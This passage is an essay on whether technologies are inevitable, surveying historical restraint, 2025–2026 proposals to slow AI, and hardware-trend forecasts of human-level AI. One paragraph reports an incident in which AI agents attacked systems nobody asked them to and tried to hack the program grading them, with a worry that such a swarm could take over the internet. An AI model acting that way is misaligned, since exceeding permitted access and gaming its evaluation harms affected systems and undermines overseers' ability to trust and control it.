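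A museum eventually built Babbage's Difference Engine, long after electronic computers had made it useless. It had gone unbuilt because nobody was willing to pay for it. Together, the telephone and the Difference Engine suggest that one inventor makes little difference to when a technology arrives if many people want it, but that it can be delayed for generations if few do.

A long delay before an invention doesn't always mean that people could have made it sooner. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, argues that a practical computer was impossible before the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907. People had strong reasons to want one and had completed several working machines without tubes, but tubes made computers roughly a thousand times faster. Few claims that an invention had to wait for a particular part are as well supported.

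### Replacing one inventor and stopping them all

When several people make the same discovery independently, it shows only that someone else could have made it if one of them had not. Bell could not have prevented the telephone by abstaining alone, just as Otto Hahn could not have prevented the discovery of nuclear fission. But a law against sending speech along wires would also have applied to Elisha Gray, who was working on the telephone independently.

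Merton wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified because historians know who solved a problem but rarely how many people tried. He worried about funding agencies that wanted to avoid duplication by paying for only one or two projects on each question. He warned that if they reduced the number of researchers far enough, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

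Under Price's formula, if m is proportional to the number of people working on a problem, cutting that number by 90% would reduce a 99% chance of discovery within 20 years to 37%.

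## Whether states and companies have held back from a technology they could build

Governments and companies have sometimes chosen not to build technologies they could have built, and some held out for decades while rivals went ahead. The historical record is therefore more mixed than Vinge's view of competition suggests. Preventing an invention requires stopping everyone who could make it, and if Vinge was right, at least one rival will always refuse to hold back.

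### Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, answered that he was haunted by the feeling that "unless we are successful" there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also raised the possibility that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

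| Date | Kennedy's fear | States with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | | 4 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |
| End of 1979 | Up to 25 | 7, or 8 with South Africa |
| 2026 | | 9 |

Kennedy feared that 11 to 16 new nuclear powers would emerge in twelve years, but only three did. That count includes Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb but probably built its first around 1967, and India, which is counted from its test in 1974. In the half-century since, Pakistan and North Korea have also become nuclear powers. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them.

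Kennedy made his forecast conditional with the words "unless we are successful". *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) replaces them with an ellipsis. The forecast can look badly wrong, especially without those words. Kennedy was talking about a test ban, and that August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial one, which still allowed underground tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The low number of nuclear states therefore doesn't show that Kennedy was wrong, and nobody knows how many states would have built the bomb without the treaties. He also attached no probability to any of his numbers.

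The count is harder to reconcile with the view that states build whatever gives them an advantage. Borretti remarks that nuclear proliferation would once have been much easier to call inevitable than superintelligence is now, since Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all wanted the bomb and even North Korea could build one. Sweden had the reactors and the scientists but gave up in the late 1960s. Taiwan and South Korea ran weapons programmes in the 1970s until the United States put heavy pressure on them to stop. Competition still mattered to these governments, but the United States changed the payoffs in the earlier game. Its protection made the bomb less useful to them, and they risked losing that protection if they built one.

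Restraint has limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but it did not prevent their invention. The United States built the first bomb in wartime, and nobody tried seriously to prevent it, so the case can't show whether such an attempt would have worked. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and a technology that is dangerous as soon as one builder has it would require far more effective restraint.

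### Cloning and gene editing

In 1996 scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Researchers in Oregon made cloned human embryos for stem cells in 2013, and a Chinese team announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. A company founded by a UFO religion claimed in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but nobody has given credible evidence of one.

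States and companies have held back from cloning people for almost 30 years, since the birth of Dolly the sheep. Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it, so the law can't be the whole explanation. A clinic that tried would probably cause many miscarriages and might produce sick children, for the sake of a few customers who mostly have other ways to become parents. Difficulty may also explain some of the restraint, since nobody has shown that a cloned human embryo can survive to birth. The founders of Mechanize are probably right that cloning gives nobody a quick advantage, because a country that cloned its best physicist would have to wait 25 years to learn whether the clone was also a great physicist.

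Restraint failed with heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. The editing tool CRISPR made the work cheap after 2012. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited DNA was born in 2019. He Jiankui wanted scientific fame, and he needed only a small team and cooperative fertility doctors.

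A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China then made the practice a specific crime. The norm mostly held after that. Over the next six years nobody else was publicly known to have done the same, although by 2025 start-ups were raising money for research on editing embryos. In Kelly's terms, gene-edited babies were inevitable in the weak sense, because somebody made them at least once, but they have not come into general use. Three children make very little difference to human heredity as a whole. But if a single superintelligence would change everything, one developer who, like He, needed hardly anyone's consent could be enough.

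### Supersonic airliners

In 1971 the US Congress cut off funding for a supersonic airliner, larger than Concorde, that Boeing was designing, although supporters had warned that Europe and the Soviet Union would take the market. Two years later American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Britain and France first flew Concorde in 1969 and carried passengers on it from 1976 to 2003. The Soviet Union flew its own supersonic airliner two months before Concorde but used it for passengers for less than a year.

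Congress lost very little by ignoring the warning. Supersonic aircraft roughly halved the time to cross the Atlantic, but they burned a lot of fuel to carry about 100 passengers, and oil prices rose steeply after 1973. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and no company had a successor ready when the last one retired.

Restraint is hard to separate from poor economics here, because the ban on overland supersonic flight closed many routes that might have been profitable. A better test began in June 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban after 52 years. If airlines soon fly supersonic passengers across America, the ban was a major reason they hadn't done so before, but if the aircraft are still unprofitable, it probably wasn't.

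### Biological weapons

The United States already had biological weapons when President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His government thought nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack, and that biological weapons were unreliable on a battlefield. It also had reason not to draw attention to a cheap weapon that poorer states could copy. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling such weapons, took effect in 1975.

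The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992. The cheating had gone on for 17 years. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, and the plants could pass for vaccine factories. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

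Both sides of the dispute can cite this case. The United States has held back for more than half a century, including the years when its main rival was cheating, so competition does not always stop a country from holding back. But the Americans thought they were giving up very little. The Soviet violation also shows that signing an agreement does little to restrain a country when nobody can check whether it complies.

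The number of states able to cheat also matters. If ten states can build a weapon and each has a 2% chance per year of secretly breaking an agreement not to, the chance that all ten keep the agreement for a decade is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. With two such states, it is 67%. If inspections cut each state's yearly chance of cheating to 0.2%, the chance that all ten keep the agreement for a decade rises to 82%.

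### Restraint when the stakes were high

Cloned babies and supersonic flights were worth so little that giving them up proves little. The research group AI Impacts went looking for harder cases. As defined in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a case counts if two conditions hold:

- Some actor might have expected to capture substantial value from pursuing a technology.
- The actor did not pursue it, because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect that actor.

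The second condition excludes companies that were only protecting themselves. For AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, researchers collected candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing. The paper lists three cases that they investigated. It includes human genetic engineering and biological weapons only among the plausible cases that they had not investigated.

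| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | Restraint dates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Global organisations, large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | 1974 |

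Geoengineering here means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might cost only $1–10 billion a year, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Climate scientists and campaigners prevented most of the research. Part of their taboo depended on very few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. Opponents still stopped outdoor experiments, arguing in part that nobody had shown them to be safe, although this is hard to show without running experiments.

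Early restraint can keep a technology unattractive for decades, as it did with nuclear power. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost of a new plant by the same fraction. Public opposition and safety rules then raised the cost of building one in the United States about tenfold. Companies built fewer plants and so learned less about building them cheaply, which made the next plant harder to justify.

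In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Doing this sooner might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first such trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines on ordinary evidence. According to AI Impacts, this kind of caution arises partly because regulators are blamed when something they approve goes wrong but rarely face consequences for blocking something good.

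It is unclear who was really tempted in these cases. A cooler planet would benefit everyone, including countries that paid nothing, and Pfizer could not have charged for most of the lives that an earlier vaccine would have saved. AI Impacts says it can't tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason for doubt. A list of resisted temptations also can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the temptations that people gave in to, just as Merton's list left out discoveries made only once.

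### How frontier AI compares

Four features recur in the cases where restraint at least partly held. The last row gives ratings for the most advanced AI as of late 2026.

| Technology | Few suppliers | Visible facilities | Doubtful reward | Moral revulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | No | Some |
| Human cloning | No | No | Yes | Strong |
| Heritable gene editing | No | No | Yes | Strong |
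| Supersonic airliners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Partly | Strong |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Partly | No | Growing |

None of the four factors is present in every case. Doubtful reward is present in the most cases, and it is the factor that AI most clearly lacks. On these ratings, frontier AI looks most like nuclear weapons, where states restrained the spread of the technology but not its creation.

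AI is easier to restrict than biotechnology when it comes to suppliers. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments could enforce caps on computing power because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. A biologist intent on harm doesn't depend on any comparable supply chain. This advantage lasts only as long as the leading AI methods need so many of those chips.

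It is more doubtful that inspectors could detect a banned AI project. They can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Detection also depends on the project's size. One threshold that American legislators have proposed for advanced AI is 10²⁵ computing operations in training. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 managed, 1,000 chips would reach the threshold in under ten months, and they would fit in an ordinary commercial building. The frontier projects of 2026 are far larger and easier to find, so a treaty could catch those but miss a violator who trained a model slowly using older methods.

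By September 2026 Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Even a market one-hundredth that size would give the company a strong reason to continue developing AI. The benefits of AI go largely to whoever sells it, unlike those of a cooler planet.

Moral revulsion is harder to judge. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described a public that disliked data centres and was frightened by talk of doom. But the taboo on geoengineering took hold when the field was small and new, whereas AI has a huge body of research and many people who have staked their careers on it. Cloning also never had satisfied customers, while many of the people who fear superintelligence use AI at work.

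### Benefits first, dangers later

The natural reply to all these precedents is that AI's rewards are much larger than those of the earlier technologies and arrive before its dangers. Each new model earns money, helps scientists or strengthens an army. Any catastrophe would come from a later model that nobody can identify in advance, so there is never an obvious moment to stop.

Suppose each generation of AI brings its builder 10 units of benefit, a disaster would do the world 1,000 units of harm, and the chance of disaster is 0.1% for the first generation and doubles with each one after that. The expected harm from each successive generation is then 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, so a builder who counted all of it would stop after four generations, at a total risk of 1.5%. A builder who counts only a quarter of the harm, because the rest falls on other people, would continue for six generations,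 at a total risk of 6.2%. A builder who counts all the harm but thinks the risk is a quarter of its true size would also continue for six.

This is a good reason to expect that companies won't stop on their own. It is a weaker argument against regulation, which exists partly to make companies take account of harm to others. The order of events also helps people who want a limit, because they can ask to keep the benefits that have already arrived. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI. Aguirre likewise wants governments to block superhuman general-purpose systems while companies keep selling powerful tools.

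Some of the dangers have already appeared. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His other reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. Accidents have shaped restraint before, and opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima.

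### Proposals to stop or slow superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and, from the American right, Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The statement was a few lines long and had no date, no means of enforcement and no definition of "safely". Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered their much longer draft agreement a month later.

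In July 2026, senior staff at the largest AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other industry leaders then said they supported pacing development, according to CBS News's *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026).

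On 12 September Amodei published his essay. It had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Within nine hours Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had endorsed the direction. In January Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". By September he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, but he still didn't want to halt training. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

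Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The investor David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the talk of a slowdown was a bid to capture the regulators or an election trick. Karpf, by contrast, objected that companies shouldn't police themselves at all, particularly when the company proposing the rules was ahead of its competitors.

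Amodei wrote that under his proposal democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. This is Vinge's argument, except that it allows for some delay. If the lead is nine months, democracies could slow down by six months and stay ahead, but a twelve-month slowdown would put them behind unless China slowed down too.

A week and a half later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with no such limit. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to build or deploy superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms human cognition in most domains, or one that could destroy or disempower humanity. Work on systems above the 10²⁵ threshold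 would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also ban "precursor" abilities such as deceiving humans or helping design biological weapons (Roll Call, 2026, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

The bill would oblige the department to seek international agreements, but the American ban wouldn't depend on them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on these risks, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

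In mid-September, President Trump dismissed the push for AI regulation, writing that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). At the United Nations the following week, he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was ahead of China "by a lot". The claimed lead weakens the case for hurrying, because by Amodei's rule a country with a large lead has more time to be careful. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive and China as pursuing its own approach to governing AI, and thought major legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident.

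On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what he prefers to call "Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Around the same time, the White House and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline does not limit research, but Soviet and American leaders also had a hotline before they had any treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals.

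In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop it first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first concerns whether a pause would work. The other two are reasons not to want one, even if every government could enforce it. He did ask for legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic has begun working with the embedded evaluators he proposed. They could verify a slowdown if the companies agreed to one, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has never had a means of verification.

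## Whether a steady trend can fix a date

A person can accept that competition will produce superintelligence and still have no idea when. Vinge, Moravec, Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took their dates from the growth of computing power, using much the same method:

1. Estimate how many operations per second a computer needs to match a human brain.
2. Measure how many operations current computers perform, and how quickly that number doubles.
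3. Extend the growth until it reaches the brain estimate, and read off the year.

If the brain is worth B operations per second, computers now manage C, and C doubles every D years, the wait is

D × log₂(B ÷ C) years.

### Estimating the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. A retina makes about ten million detections of edges and movement per second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching a retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

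Moravec checked his estimate of the human brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated Deep Blue at a thirtieth of that estimate, and thought Kasparov might plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

Other people estimated the brain's computing power by counting its parts. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) multiplies 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. It rounds the result, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, to 10¹⁷ and treats that as an upper limit, with Moravec's figure as the lower limit. Kurzweil's *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* assumes 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, and gets 2 × 10¹⁶.

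The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. From there, the formula gives these waits:

| Brain estimate | Doublings needed | Wait at 12 months each | Wait at 18 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 6 | 6 years | 9 years |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 14 | 14 years | 21 years |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom's upper limit) | 16 | 16 years | 24 years |

Bostrom's own dates were 2004 to 2008 for the lower limit and 2015 to 2024 for the upper one.

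The date also depends on the price of the computer the forecaster has in mind. Moravec expected the biggest supercomputers to be powerful enough within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which put them in the 2020s. The two prices differ by a factor of 20,000, or about 14 doublings, so his assumption about what people would pay delayed his date by 14 to 21 years.

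### From an uncertain threshold to an uncertain date

The two limits, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷, differ by a factor of a thousand. That is about ten doublings, so the date is uncertain by 15 years if computing power doubles every 18 months, and by 20 years if it doubles every two years. Better measurements of the trend can't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes entirely from not knowing how much computing power is needed.

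The conversion also limits the effect of errors in the brain estimate. If the estimate is ten times too low, the date moves by only three to five years. Bostrom argued in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that the exact numbers therefore mattered little, since computers would almost certainly reach human-level power well before 2050. That is a sensible use of the trend, but it supports only a claim about the first half of the century and can't identify a particular year.

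People who used the method reached very different years. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, Moravec projected in 1978 that brain-equivalent hardware would be cheap within ten years. In 1988 another researcher, David Waltz, projected human-level hardware for 2017. By 1998 Moravec had moved his date to the 2020s. Computing power had grown quickly throughout, so his date moved more because he raised his estimate of how much computing the brain does than because the trend failed.

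The hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. In a note added to his paper in October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, above Moravec's figure for the brain. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, also within Bostrom's range. By 2022 a graphics card costing about $1,600 could do roughly 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second, so Moravec was about right on cheap hardware too.

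By this measure, 2005 was a reasonable earliest date for a computer as powerful as a brain. But Bostrom also wrote in his note that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

### Hardware without software

A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program that makes it think. In 1998 Bostrom expected researchers to find one by studying how the brain learns. His "wild guess" was that they would know enough in about fifteen years, around 2012. Nothing in the hardware trend supported that estimate. In 2008 he clarified that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

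Others guessed differently about how soon intelligent machines would follow the necessary hardware. In 1978 Moravec thought machines as intelligent as humans would begin to appear as soon as the hardware did, provided software kept pace. Waltz allowed another twenty years. In 2015 Richard Sutton gave even odds that the software would follow within ten years of sufficient hardware.

Suppose the hardware is equally likely to arrive at any point in a 15-year period, and the software takes anywhere from 0 to 20 years more. The combined range is then 35 years, with 90% of the probability in the middle 24. Knowing the exact hardware date would still leave a range of 20 years.

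The lag could also be much longer. In a talk, Vinge (2005) considered whether the best achievable software might improve only in proportion to the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then improve software by the same amount, so software would improve at a constant rate while hardware grew exponentially. If that were true, he expected large software projects to fail and demand for new hardware to weaken. He called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing".

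A third gap is between the price of computing and how much of it researchers buy. Bostrom quoted Moravec's explanation of why AI had stalled for decades. In the mid-1960s, AI researchers used machines costing $10 million. By the early 1980s they had to settle for $100,000 machines, and by the 1990s they did much of their work on personal computers. Prices fell by a factor of thousands, but budgets fell about as fast, so the power of the leading AI systems stayed at about a million instructions per second, which Moravec compared to the brain of an insect.

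Computing prices kept falling on trend, but the computing power used for AI stayed flat because funders chose to spend less. In the 2020s companies chose to spend more, and that computing power grew much faster than falling prices alone would have allowed. A forecast based on prices therefore relies on an unstated assumption about how much people will decide to spend.

### How far the trend itself can wander

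Even a well-established trend is noisy. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how large an error a forecaster should expect. They modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so a bad year leaves all later costs higher than they would have been. The typical size of the yearly shocks is measured by their standard deviation, K.

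Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, and then extends it t years ahead. The error has two sources:

- The t future shocks each have a variance of K², so together they contribute K²t.
- The estimated drift is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K² ÷ m. The forecaster multiplies the drift by t, which multiplies the variance by t² and contributes K²t² ÷ m.

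The expected squared error is the sum:

K² × (t + t²/m).

A longer history reduces only the second part of the error. The first part would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. If the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes, the squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is larger by a factor of (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3). This factor doubles the squared error when m is 5 but adds only about 6% when m is 37.

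For transistors, Farmer and Lafond's 38 years of data give a K of 0.24 and a drift of −0.50, meaning that costs fell by about 39% a year. The trend moves the logarithm of cost by 0.50 a year, so dividing an error in that logarithm by 0.50 converts it to years. The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) when K is treated as known.

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 10 past changes | 37 past changes |
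|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 10 | 2.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 20 | 4.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 40 | 9.1 years | 6.8 years | 4.4 years |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by forecasting from past dates. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels and computer memory. Each forecast used only five past changes. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. When they allowed for this, the model fitted well, although it needed more correlation than they had measured on average in the individual technologies. The correction adds about a third to the errors in the table.

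Their test slightly overstated how accurate forecasts would have been, because they started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, and a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress also tended to be a little slower than predicted, though few technologies had enough data to test this.

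Still, computing is one of the easier technologies to put dates on. A 20-year forecast of transistor costs based on 37 past changes would typically be wrong by three or four years, even after the correction. The errors are about three times as large for solar panels, whose costs fell more slowly relative to the noise. For brain-equivalent hardware, the main uncertainty is the 15 or 20 years from the estimate of the brain's computing power.

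### Kurzweil's law and the S-curve

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) treated the growth of computing as part of a general "law of accelerating returns". The law holds that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress keeps getting faster. A single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, at which point another takes over. In computing, relays replaced electromechanical machines, and vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits followed. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular computing to come next.

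In Moravec's data, the computing power that $1,000 could buy doubled faster over time. It rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two. The doubling time fell to 18 months in the 1980s and seemed to be about 12 months by the late 1990s. Moravec saw a hint of further acceleration in the graph.

The power of the fastest supercomputers doubled about every 13 months between Bostrom's figures for 1997 and 2005, and about every 17 months between Blue Gene/L and Summit. Growth remained exponential, but a forecaster who had expected the doubling time to keep shrinking would have predicted too early a date.

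The standard objection to Kurzweil is that exponential growth always ends. Bostrom agreed that it must, and thought Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, was of little use for predicting more than about fifteen years ahead. By that standard, he should not have trusted it beyond 2012, but his dates for reaching the upper estimate of the brain's computing power were 2015 and 2024.

The end of a steady trend is hard to detect in advance. On the simplest S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling a technology has already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, a yearly growth rate of 0.50 has fallen only to 0.45, a drop much smaller than the typical yearly shock of 0.24 for transistors. Extrapolating the old trend from that point would put the technology past its ceiling in about five years.

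People who predict the end of a trend often predict it too soon. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that chips could hardly improve further. The details on a chip were close in size to the wavelength of the light that printed them, and heat, radiation and stray atoms were causing trouble. Chip progress then sped up. Solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, and companies paid to develop them when they needed them.

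Bostrom counted four handovers from one computing technology to the next. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of another success by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts, then dividing the first by the second. This gives 5/6, or 83%, for the next handover. The rule is crude, but it shows why four successes make continued growth likely but don't guarantee it. Moravec explained the growth by saying that "where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way". If he was right, growth depends on people continuing to pay for it.

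### When the trend speeds up

The people who extended these curves correctly identified computing power as the main driver of AI when many researchers were trying to program intelligence by hand, and that was more important than getting the year right. Moravec predicted that large computers would learn from huge sets of examples and that companies would then copy the results into many smaller machines, which is roughly how AI companies work today. Bostrom doubted that backpropagation, an existing method of training neural networks, would work for large ones. It worked once researchers had enough computing power, without the detailed understanding of the brain that he was waiting for.

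A date projected from a trend can also be too late, because progress can speed up. The research group Epoch AI believes that AI capabilities began to improve faster in early 2024. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that people were saying just then that pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, was reaching its limits.

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported OpenAI's loss figures for models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cited them as evidence that progress from pretraining had not stalled. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the AI evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and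 by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Suppose a forecaster in February 2026 expected some new ability to appear when loss fell by another 0.1. The old trend puts that four and a half years away, and the new trend less than eight months away. Farmer and Lafond found that breaks in cost trends were too small and too rare to prevent forecasting, but a break of this size would make almost any confident date wrong.

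Whether the faster rate will last depends on its cause. AI may be speeding up the research, but gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed progress then arrived all at once. The numbers are consistent with this. From February to mid-November, the new rate amounts to a fall of about 0.12, or more than five years of progress at the old rate. But the old rate is an average that includes the stalled years. If OpenAI made all its progress from early 2022 to early 2026 in the two years when it wasn't stalled, its normal rate was 0.044 a year. At that rate, two years of delayed progress plus nine months of new progress also come to about 0.12. If so, the trend will soon slow down again.

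Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, even when loss stays the same, the capabilities of open-weight models (those with downloadable weights) rise about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss.

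Forecasters now often extend a different trend, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but for models released since 2024 it has doubled about every three and a half months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The old threshold problem returns here as a disagreement about how long a task AI can already complete. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that extrapolated benchmark results give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI measured on its own internal work. That gap is about five doublings, so if both measures grow at the same rate, it amounts to about three years at the older pace and 18 months at the newer one. Naam argues that the internal measure is growing much more slowly, in which case the gap in years will widen.

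## How earlier dates for human-level AI have fared

Most people who have named a year for human-level AI relied at least partly on judgement, even when they also extrapolated from a trend. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 AI predictions made since 1950 and collected for the Singularity Institute, 95 of which gave a date for AI that could match human thinking.

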